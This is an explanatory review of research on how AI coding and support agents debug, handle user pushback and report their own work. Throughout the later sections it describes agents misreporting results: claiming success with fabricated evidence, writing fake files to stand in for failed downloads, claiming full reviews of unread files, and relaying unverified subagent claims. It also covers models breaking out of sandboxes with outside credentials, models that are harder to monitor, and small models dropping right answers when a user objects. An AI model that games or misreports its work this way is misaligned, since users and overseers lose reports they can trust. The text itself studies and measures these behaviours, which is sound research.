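Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, had 18 models write short Python programs from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems. Each model had up to five more attempts at a problem after its first solution failed. Adnan and Kuhn describe the effectiveness of attempt $t$ with an exponential curve:

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $E_0$ is the share of problems solved on the first try, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which effectiveness falls. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, $\lambda$ was 0.77, so each attempt was a little less than half as effective as the one before. Adnan and Kuhn estimate that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. The curve fitted some models poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every problem within two attempts, which left no decline to measure. Problems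 this easy provide little evidence about current leading models.

A falling success rate doesn't prove that an assistant gets worse at debugging, because the easy faults tend to get fixed first. Suppose half of all faults are easy, with a 60% chance of repair on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The success rate is 35% on the first attempt, 25% on the second and 18% on the third, even though the assistant's chance of fixing any given fault stays the same.

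Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that the conversation itself is part of the problem, because failed attempts that remain in it mislead the model on its next try. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$ and every later one with a lower probability $p_1$:

$$P(\text{success within } K \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

Yang fitted this formula to published results from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 81% in three. If the attempts had been independent, three would have solved 99%. The formula matches Verdent's result almost exactly, but a formula with one unknown can always match one number.

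Yang also gives results for two agents that started afresh on every attempt. The last column below applies the formula to all three.

| Agent | How it retried | First attempt | All attempts | If attempts were independent | Implied chance for each later attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent | Same conversation | 76% | 81% (3 attempts) | 99% | 11% |
| USEagent | Fresh start | 33% | 50% (5 attempts) | 87% | 7% |
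| OpenHands | Fresh start | 27% | 44% (5 attempts) | 79% | 7% |

The agents that started afresh also did far worse on later attempts, although they had no old conversation to mislead them. Yang attributes their shortfall to some tasks being harder than others, which could also explain Verdent's. Whatever the reason, an assistant that fixes 76% of faults on the first try should forecast well below 76% for its second try at a fault it failed to fix.

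### When agents repeat a fix and when they switch

The best recent evidence on what agents do after a mistake is *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by agents built on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI model drafted labels for each run, then two people checked and labelled it. They marked the point after which the agent never recovered and recorded what it mostly did from then on.

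| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Median number of further steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could no longer change the result | 28% | 9 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 |

Agents more often tried new repairs based on the same wrong diagnosis than repeated the same approach. Those repairs took up 39% of all steps after the point of no return.

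In one run, the agent had to create a shared folder at a particular location. Its first command used sudo, a program that runs other commands with administrator rights, and failed because sudo wasn't found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. Its second command created the folder without sudo but used sudo for the next step, which produced the same error. That step would run only if the first had succeeded, so the folder now existed. The agent didn't notice this and tried two other locations. It set up the permissions correctly at the last one, checked them, and finished with the folder in the wrong place.

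Agents recovered from at least one mistake in 71% of successful runs. These recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts at recovery. About three-quarters of both successful and failed runs contained a visible sign of an error. Among these runs, agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful ones, but responded before it was too late in only 37% of the failed ones.

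Timing explains part of that difference. In 39% of the failed runs, the agent had no step left between its decisive mistake and the point of no return. Half of the failed runs had passed that point by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble typically appeared around step 16. Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting how long an agent tries to recover, since successful recoveries are short. But a recovery may take longer because the fault is harder, in which case stopping early would not make the fault easier to fix.

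How often agents get stuck in loops depends on the model and on what counts as a loop. In an early experiment, repeatedly failing to edit a file accounted for 23.4% of GPT-4's failures. *RepoLaunch* (2026) puts the figure below 4% for newer models, though on different tasks. *Pairing Matters* (2026) uses a much broader category for lightweight coding agents, which covers stalling, repeating ineffective actions and running out of steps. This category accounted for 386 failures, or 35% of the total, but an agent can run out of steps without looping.

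Loops also occur in real use. *Wink* (2026) reviewed coding sessions that developers had marked as disliked. Some agents repeated the same tool call or kept failing to fix errors they had introduced. The researchers treat three or more similar calls in a row as a warning sign. Because the review covered only disliked sessions, it can't show how common loops are overall.

### Why a model repeats a command that has just failed

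An agent's record normally contains the failed command word for word, followed by the error message. The message should discourage another try, but language models also tend to copy text that they have just read. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured which influence is stronger. If $C$ is the record before the attempt, $a$ the failed action and $o$ the error message, the effect of recording the failure is

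$$G = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C, a, o)$$

A positive $G$ means that the record makes the model less likely to repeat the action. $G$ was negative for all six models tested, so the record made them more likely to repeat it. When Gumaan compared four possible actions, the failed action's share of the probability rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the command had run. The model was still much more likely to repeat the command, and Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the presence of the command's text. Telling the model not to repeat the command didn't help. Replacing the command with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect and stopped exact repeats.

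The models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial assistants have. The copying effect weakened as the models got larger, so it may be slight in the commercial assistants.

### Does starting again help?

Adnan and Kuhn tested fresh starts on nine models by clearing the conversation partway through the six attempts and giving the model only the original problem. They tried two restart points. With the later one, all nine models solved more problems than they did without a restart. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, going from 73% to 82%. With the earlier one, seven models improved and two each solved one fewer problem. The researchers had used the same problems to choose when each model should restart, so the benefit could be smaller on new problems.

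In Gumaan's experiments, deleting the failed attempt led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats. Gumaan ran the models without randomness, so a model given the original record again produced the original command again. Commercial assistants usually generate text with some randomness, so a new chat may produce a different fix, but it can also produce the same one.

*SWE-Trail* (2026) describes a repair that an agent failed in five separate attempts, each time making the same one-line edit without testing it. The researchers then monitored new attempts for an edit followed by more reading and no test. When this happened, they had the agent propose eight possible next actions. Four of the five new attempts succeeded, including the one described in detail, where one of the eight proposed actions was to run the relevant tests. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate their method, but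 it shows that several fresh starts can all miss the same check.

A restart can also keep some of the earlier work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a method that drops the old conversation but keeps the code changes, which the new run can inspect, adopt or discard. This worked better than starting from nothing. The researchers avoided long written summaries of the failed attempt because these tied the new run to the old reasoning. Gumaan's short descriptions may have helped because they named the failure without repeating the reasoning behind it. A user starting a new chat may therefore do better to include a brief list of what she tried and what happened than to paste in the old conversation, though neither experiment tested this with users.

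### When the user objects

Unlike "The error is still there," "Are you sure?" doesn't report a test result, but it may still be evidence if the user objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure of its diagnosis, and the user would object to 60% of wrong diagnoses and 20% of right ones. After an objection, the assistant should be 44% sure (0.14 / 0.32). If the user objects to right and wrong diagnoses equally often, it should remain 70% sure. In both cases, the assistant can't tell from the objection what the right diagnosis is.

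In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the objection from the information that comes with it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. Tran then continued every conversation with different second messages.

| Second message from the user | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 5 | 0 |
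| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
| Gives a wrong answer without objecting | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 15 | 65 |

When the user only objected, the model abandoned 60% of its right answers and corrected 15% of its wrong ones. When the user supplied an answer, the model mostly adopted it, whether it was right or wrong. Tran attributes most of the 15 losses in the last row to the scoring method, which sometimes marked an already right answer as wrong. The other models, most with 3 to 14 billion parameters, also corrected far more errors when given the right answer than when simply asked again.

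The 81 wrong answers were hard to correct without that help. Repeated requests, up to the tenth turn, corrected three of them, and a fresh chat corrected none. But Tran ran the models without randomness, so a fresh chat with the same question was likely to produce the same wrong answer. In a follow-up with four models, Tran inserted a sentence from a reference document. The best sentence that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while the best sentence without the answer corrected at most 12%. Most feedback in troubleshooting also lacks the answer. A user who writes "It still won't print" tells the assistant that its fix failed, but not which fix would work.

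The model's stated confidence didn't follow its accuracy either. On average, confidence fell by 10 points when Tran asked for the answer again, although accuracy barely changed. It fell by 15 points when the user supplied the right answer, even though accuracy rose from 60% to 85%. In another small model, Phi-4, stated confidence rose after every kind of message Tran compared.

In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang and colleagues gave four open models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, a series of hints in guessing games and quiz questions. Each hint added information, so confidence should have risen. They measured whether it did with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if confidence rises at every turn and close to 0 if it shows no trend. Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence had a τ of about 0.17 in the two guessing games and 0.44 to 0.47 in the quizzes. In the guessing games,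 its confidence also differed from its accuracy by an average of 60 points or more.

Confidence might also rise just because a conversation gets longer. To check, the researchers replaced a real hint with an empty exchange in which the model asked whether the hint was valid and the user said yes. One of their own methods was the best of those they compared at distinguishing real hints from filler. It uses the model's internal probability, which a user never sees, that the hints are enough to settle the answer.

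Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, studied pushback instead of hints. They asked short factual questions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then tried to persuade the models to change their answers. Calibration error for stated confidence grew at the second turn in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, it rose from 0.22 to 0.42. In 24% of the conversations where confidence calculated from token probabilities increased, the answer changed from right to wrong.

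For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, this experiment and Tran's had opposite results. Calibration error rose from 0.44 to 0.58 in one and fell from 0.50 to 0.38 in the other. In Tran's, the model's stated confidence was about 30 points below its accuracy both before and after the pushback. The two experiments used different persuasive messages and different methods of eliciting confidence, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

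These results are most relevant to help given only by chat, where the assistant can't inspect the computer. A user who says "I think it's the router" is suggesting an answer, and a small model may adopt it even if it is wrong. An agent that can run commands could test the router instead, but trivia experiments don't measure whether it would. Larger models may also be better at defending a right answer.

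Confidence should rise with every turn in the hint experiments, but in the example of causes A, B and C it should rise slightly and then fall. A fix can also fail even when the diagnosis is right, so an assistant that rules out cause A for good at the first complaint will never check whether it applied the fix properly.

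## How often do assistants report success that tests contradict?

If an agent wrongly reports that a repair succeeded, the user may not know to object, and the session may end with the fault still there. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing agents' reports with the final state of the system or with a record of the agents' actions. Their results vary widely, partly because they count different mistakes and divide by different totals.

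### False successes and overclaims

An agent fixing the backup that stopped running after an update might restore the missing permission, accurately report doing so, and add that the backup works again. If the backup still fails because a saved password has also expired, the agent's report is a false success but not an overclaim.

Suppose restoring the permission did fix the backup, and the agent writes that it ran a test backup and opened the saved files to check them. If its record contains no such test, this is an overclaim but not a false success. The user is still worse off, because she will probably skip a check she thinks the agent has made.

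Because the two errors need different checks, researchers have mostly measured them separately.

### Customer-service agents

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false successes in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program checked whether each run left the simulated system in the correct state, and 1,730 runs failed this check.

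Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. A run counted as a completion claim if the message used phrases such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set", and as an honest failure if it used phrases such as "I cannot" or offered to transfer the customer to a human. If a message contained both kinds of wording, or neither, Advani classed the run as ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success (share of failures) | Honest failure | Ambiguous | False success (share of all runs) |
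|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |

Sorting by phrases is crude, but 91.5% of the labels matched a manual check of 200 runs, which excluded ambiguous ones. A failed run can also end with a literally true statement, such as "your reservation has been cancelled" when the agent should have left the booking alone.

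The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and was between about 30% and 35% for the two Claude models. These figures pool the three domains, so a model that failed mostly in telecom would appear less prone to false reports than one that failed mostly in retail. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but Advani found that it tended to use this reasoning to justify why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

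A user usually wants to know something else: when the agent claims success, how likely is it that the task failed? If $f$ is the failure rate, $c_f$ the share of failures that end in a completion claim, and $c_s$ the share of successes that do, then

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{f\,c_f}{f\,c_f + (1-f)\,c_s}$$

The airline agents failed 22% of their runs and claimed success after 45% of those failures. If they also claimed success after every successful run, about 11% of their success claims were false. That share depends heavily on the failure rate. Late in a session, when the easy fixes have run out, an agent may fail 80% of the time. If it claimed success after 45% of those failures and after every successful run, 64% of its success claims would be false.

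### Telecom, where the customer can see the device

Telecom is the closest of the three domains to technical help, because its tasks include troubleshooting a customer's device. The customer can also act on the device and see the result, whereas only the agent can change anything in the airline and retail tasks. A telecom agent that says a connection is fixed may therefore learn from the customer's next message that it is still down.

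Agents may report more honestly when a user can check, which could explain the 3% in telecom. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain in the benchmark where users can check and it produced only 15 false successes. Its tasks also differ from those in the other two domains, and its agents failed half as often.

The labelling may have lowered the telecom figure too. Several of the phrases that mark a completion claim are about refunds and bookings. "Your mobile data is working again" matches none of them, so Advani's method would class a run that ended with it as ambiguous. This can't explain the whole gap, though. If every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would still be only 21%, less than half the airline figure.

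Hand-offs may matter more, because a telecom agent that runs out of troubleshooting steps and transfers the customer to a human counts as honest even if it would have claimed success without that option.

A researcher could test the hypothesis by running the same telecom tasks twice, once with a customer who can see the device and once with a customer who can't. The benefit might still be smaller outside the benchmark, because a real customer may close the chat as soon as she reads that the problem is solved, while a simulated customer keeps answering until the conversation ends.

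Advani found a much higher share, 75.8%, among older agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, shopping, payment and music apps. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, so the figure is now of historical interest. It covers 1,879 failed runs in which the agent entered "success" or "fail" in a database. The agent entered "success" in 1,425 of them. These entries needed no interpretation, so phrase matching can't have created the false successes. They were most common on the easiest tasks, where agents entered "success" after 88% of their failures, compared with 70% on the hardest.

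### Reviews that skipped files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested for overclaims by asking agents to review large sets of files and write a one-page brief on each. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. In the other two, the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs or plans a software team's work from 519 documents.

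The agents could have done the whole job. The researchers confirmed that each set of files fit within the amount of text that each of the eight commercial models can handle at once. These models worked in their own companies' command-line programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models worked in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

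A program then searched each run's record for files the agent had read. It counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool output. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%).

The agents' prompt included an instruction to report how they scoped their review. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each agent's brief and final message with the list of unread files. It classified 409 of the 774 incomplete reviews as falsely claiming to be complete and 213 as not mentioning the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. Only the 409, or 36% of all runs, are overclaims, because not mentioning an unread file is not a claim to have read it.

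| Model | Runs with unread files | Of those: false claim of a full review | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
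| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two scenarios) | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so one or two overlooked files can't explain most of these claims.

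The method misses some overclaims. In 18% of the runs where the agent touched every file, it read less than half of the lines. An agent in one of these runs could have claimed to have read every file in full, and the researchers would not have counted that as an overclaim.

### What the skipped files contained

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. An agent that skipped the relevant file could not warn the user about the defect, and if it claimed a full review in its brief, she had no reason to check the file herself.

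Agents missed 58% of the defects when they falsely claimed a full review, 42% when they skipped files without mentioning it, and 32% when they touched every file. They missed the most, 77%, when they admitted skipping files, but those users at least knew that the review was incomplete. Many of the admissions came from the proof scenario, where the defects were hard to spot.

These percentages pool different models and scenarios, so they don't measure the effect of the claim itself. The unreported defects are easier to explain by what the agents read. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the lines needed to identify them, and less than 2% otherwise.

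An agent could read a file without checking it. The researchers gave a model a single flawed proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly without noting the change. It also reported that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one in the file with no justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model was reconstructing a familiar argument instead of reading the one in the file, but they haven't established this.

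### Sharing the work among subagents

Some agents can divide a job among subagents, which each work on one part and report back. To test whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues did another 1,200 runs with three Claude and three GPT models, requiring subagents in half the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files read | 87% | 97% |
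| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |
| Runs with unread files (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading runs (of 600) | 276 | 183 |
| Misleading share of runs with unread files | 81% | 94% |

Subagents made the reviews more thorough, and fewer users would have received a misleading brief. But when a review still had gaps, the brief almost never mentioned them. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading brief rose from 81% without subagents to 94% with them. Part of this increase came from GPT-5.6 Terra, which nearly always misled in both conditions and accounted for about a fifth of the incomplete reviews without subagents and a third with them. But the share also rose among the Claude models alone, from 65% to 88%.

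One possible reason is that the main agent writes a brief about files it never opened and relies solely on the subagents' reports of what they read. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### How far the OverclaimBench figures can be trusted

The researchers made the reviews demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% is not an estimate for everyday requests. Five scenarios are also a small sample, no matter how many times each model repeats them. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which could have made the test harder for Anthropic's models, although Opus 5 had the lowest misleading share.

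A good reviewer doesn't always need to open every file, so an agent that said it had searched selectively was scored as having admitted that it didn't open them all.

The 80.4% depends on the judge, but the 67.9% doesn't, because it comes from the program's search of the records. The judge, Opus 4.8, received the list of unread files and only had to interpret the agent's wording. This was easier than the task in Advani's experiments, where models had to work out from the record whether a task had succeeded and did little better than chance. Still, Opus 4.8 was judging models from its own company alongside competitors, and whether an agent made a vague admission or none at all can be a matter of interpretation. Small differences between models therefore deserve less weight than the overall pattern. The table also compares whole products, since the commercial models ran in different programs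 with different built-in instructions.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because Smyth and colleagues are withholding the files so that future models don't learn the planted defects. They plan to share the files only with vetted researchers.

In a repair, a similar false claim would be "I went through all the logs and found no errors". OverclaimBench contains no repairs, so it doesn't measure how often that statement is false. However, researchers have also found agents misreporting their work in real coding sessions.

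### When the task is impossible

An agent that wrongly reports success on an ordinary task may have sincerely misjudged the result. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by making the task impossible, so that the only honest report is that the agent couldn't do it.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents tasks with broken tools, missing files or decoy sources. They describe ten runs in detail. In some, the agent's log contained lines such as "Dose found: None" or "No results found!", but the agent still gave a definite answer. In the most serious cases, the agent wrote a medical record or policy report itself, saved it under the filename the user had asked for, and analysed it as if it had downloaded the file, so a user who opened the folder would have found the file she expected. The researchers chose these ten runs to illustrate the behaviour,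 so the runs don't show how common it is.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt, agents whose tools had failed either stated a value that the tool had not returned or invented a reason for withholding one. The result depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply marked the call as a failure. When it did, the agents reported the failure honestly.

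If a disk-checking program crashes and returns an error code, the agent will probably report that the check failed. If the program crashes but returns an empty result marked as normal, the agent has to infer that something went wrong, and it may instead tell the user that the disk is healthy. The tools are therefore part of the problem, but they can't be all of it, because OverclaimBench broke no tools and agents still reported reading files they hadn't opened.

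The 10% to 25% is a share of all cases in which a tool failed and counts only invented content, while the 80.4% in OverclaimBench is a share of incomplete reviews and also counts silence. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that tool failures are the smaller problem.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish some of their own measurements in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a broader set of alignment tests that now includes impossible tasks, "though it still has limits".

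Anthropic's November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has sections on impossible tasks and honesty, and includes an example of a model overrating its own work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage, which is about a biology exercise. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 there as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", for example overestimating how new a minor variation on existing work is.

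In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is reasonable because both models took the same test, but the flags also cover misbehaviour other than overclaiming, and an overclaim about a routine task may not be severe enough to count.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder for a monitor to detect from what it writes and does. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

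Anthropic has comparable figures for several Claude models in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping from its sandbox, the closed environment it works in. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement in staying within limits, but the figures don't measure how honestly the models reported on tasks they couldn't finish, since a model could stay in its sandbox, fail and still report success.

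OverclaimBench is a better basis for comparing the two companies because it applied the same scenarios and definitions to both. It also gives some indication of how widely one of OpenAI's remedies works. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Those reviews were long but possible, so the training may have worked for impossible tasks but not for tedious ones.

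Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected one more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Smyth and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using neutral prompts that resembled ordinary requests. If agents overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching, the OverclaimBench rates are too low.

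## What do false assurances look like in real sessions, and what do they cost?

Benchmarks measure how often agents misreport their results on tasks that researchers set, but the best evidence about ordinary work comes from coding sessions whose logs developers have made public. In many of the false reports in these logs, the agent has done some real work, such as editing a file or passing a test, but claims a result that this work doesn't establish.

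### Complaints about inaccurate reports

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. Most came from developers who saved their chat histories in public projects. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a dataset of sessions from developers who opted into public logging.

GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected or corrected it. In a second pass, it discarded almost half of these episodes because the quoted messages didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine.

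In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent gave an inaccurate account of its own work, such as claiming a success that hadn't happened. That is about 3,640 episodes, which would affect at most 18% of the sessions, if each happened in a different session. Developers objected more often to agents that broke an explicit instruction (38% of episodes) or misread what the developer wanted (27%). An episode could fall into more than one category.

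In one session, a developer asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that it had done a full review and that all ten tasks were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database was missing a required column. Asking an agent to double-check its work therefore does not guarantee an accurate answer.

Tang and colleagues counted only false claims about work already done, so the 22.58% doesn't measure how often predictions like "this will fix it" turn out to be wrong.

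Wrong diagnoses and other misreadings of the technical situation appeared in 11.56% of the episodes. In 41.01% of those, the researchers' model labeled the cause as acting before gathering enough information. That percentage is approximate because the model's cause labels matched the experts' in only 72% of a test sample.

One developer's website failed to build, and the error messages named the files responsible. The agent replied that those files didn't exist in the project and blamed an outdated configuration at the hosting service. Based on that diagnosis, the developer cleared caches and created placeholder files, then ran the build again and got errors from the same files.

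### Who corrected the problems

The conversation showed a resolution in only 9.33% of the episodes. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

The 2.99% probably understates how often agents correct themselves. Episodes were included only if the developer objected, so mistakes that an agent caught first would not appear. The other 90.67% of episodes did not all stay unresolved, since developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a fix.

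Developers often check the agent's work. In the paper that introduced the *SWE-chat* dataset, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Much of the pushback was ordinary steering, so the 50.2% figure doesn't mean that half of the agent's answers were false.

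### A larger share of fewer problems

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per user turn fell, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. That share can grow even while inaccurate reports become less common. For example, if problems fall from 20 to 10 per 100 turns and the share involving an inaccurate report rises from 20% to 25%, inaccurate reports fall from 4 to 2.5 per 100 turns.

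The share of inaccurate reports may also have grown because command-line sessions became more common over the period. Inaccurate reports made up 26.66% of episodes in those sessions, compared with 20.36% in code editors. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

The same change could explain part of the fall in problems. Command-line sessions had about 5 problems per 100 user turns, compared with 13 in code editors.

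### What the agents got wrong

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as unfaithful if the agent's record contradicts or doesn't support it, which covers both false successes and overclaims. The researchers started with 1,221 of the inaccurate reports that Tang and colleagues had identified, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They compared the claims with the agents' records and could classify 339.

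| What was wrong with the claim | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", although the agent had sent the changes to the wrong place |
| It misreported an observation | 45 (13.3%) | 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| It gave a faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | One audio component caused the silence, although no test had isolated it |
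| It credited evidence to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", although the health check was for the old version |

Some claims belong to more than one category, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

Most of the overstated successes were claims that a job was complete when part of it was missing (110) or that the software could handle a situation it couldn't (71). In another 56, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof that it had reached the goal.

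The sample contains only errors that users challenged and agents admitted. Wrong explanations are harder for users to check than overstated successes, so the sample may understate the share of wrong explanations and exaggerate the share of overstated successes.

In the audio case, a subagent suggested that one component might be losing the sound, and the main agent reported this as fact. Bypassing a whole group of components later worked, but that didn't show which of them was at fault.

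### Two repairs that failed

In one case, a user reported that a program couldn't find some of its database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, before the parts of the program that needed the tables. It then said that this "ensures tables exist" before those parts run.

The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent examined the routine itself only after the user objected. The routine split a file of SQL, the language for giving commands to databases, into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the routine discarded every command and created no tables.

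The agent had inferred that the tables would exist because the program now called the routine that should create them, but it hadn't checked that the routine worked. Running the routine and listing the tables in the database would have exposed the fault before the user restarted anything.

In another case, a plugin was hanging when OpenCode, a command-line coding agent, started up. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it separately from OpenCode, using a mock client, which is code that stands in for the real program a plugin normally communicates with. The plugin initialized in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that it "should start normally" and would not hang. The user tried it immediately, and it hung.

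The test showed that the plugin could start with a stand-in, and the agent inferred that it would also start with OpenCode's actual services. The test never contacted those services, so no number of runs could have revealed a hang that depended on them. Yang and colleagues suggest that an accurate report would have given the test result and said that startup in OpenCode still needed checking.

The word "should" makes the plugin claim partly a prediction, and the agent did ask the user to try again. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but still count the claim as unfaithful because the agent then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The database claim had no such hedge.

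### How often do work reports contain a false claim?

To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one work report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the agent's record, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained two or more.

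Unlike the figures from Tang and colleagues, this figure doesn't depend on a user noticing the error. But a miscounted to-do list carries the same weight as a false claim that a repair works, and a report with one false claim counts even if the rest of it is true. In the 409 reports the researchers later used to test an automated checker, they could judge 2,356 claims, or nearly six per report.

The researchers did not count claims they couldn't settle as unfaithful, so the true share of affected reports may be higher. Their sample also favours sessions with good records, and they don't present 37.24% as an estimate for the whole dataset.

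Using a stricter definition, the research group Transluce (2026) found a much lower rate in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, with severe overselling of success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A misleading claim counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as hiding that untested code had gone live. Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each "severe" verdict before deciding whether to overturn it.

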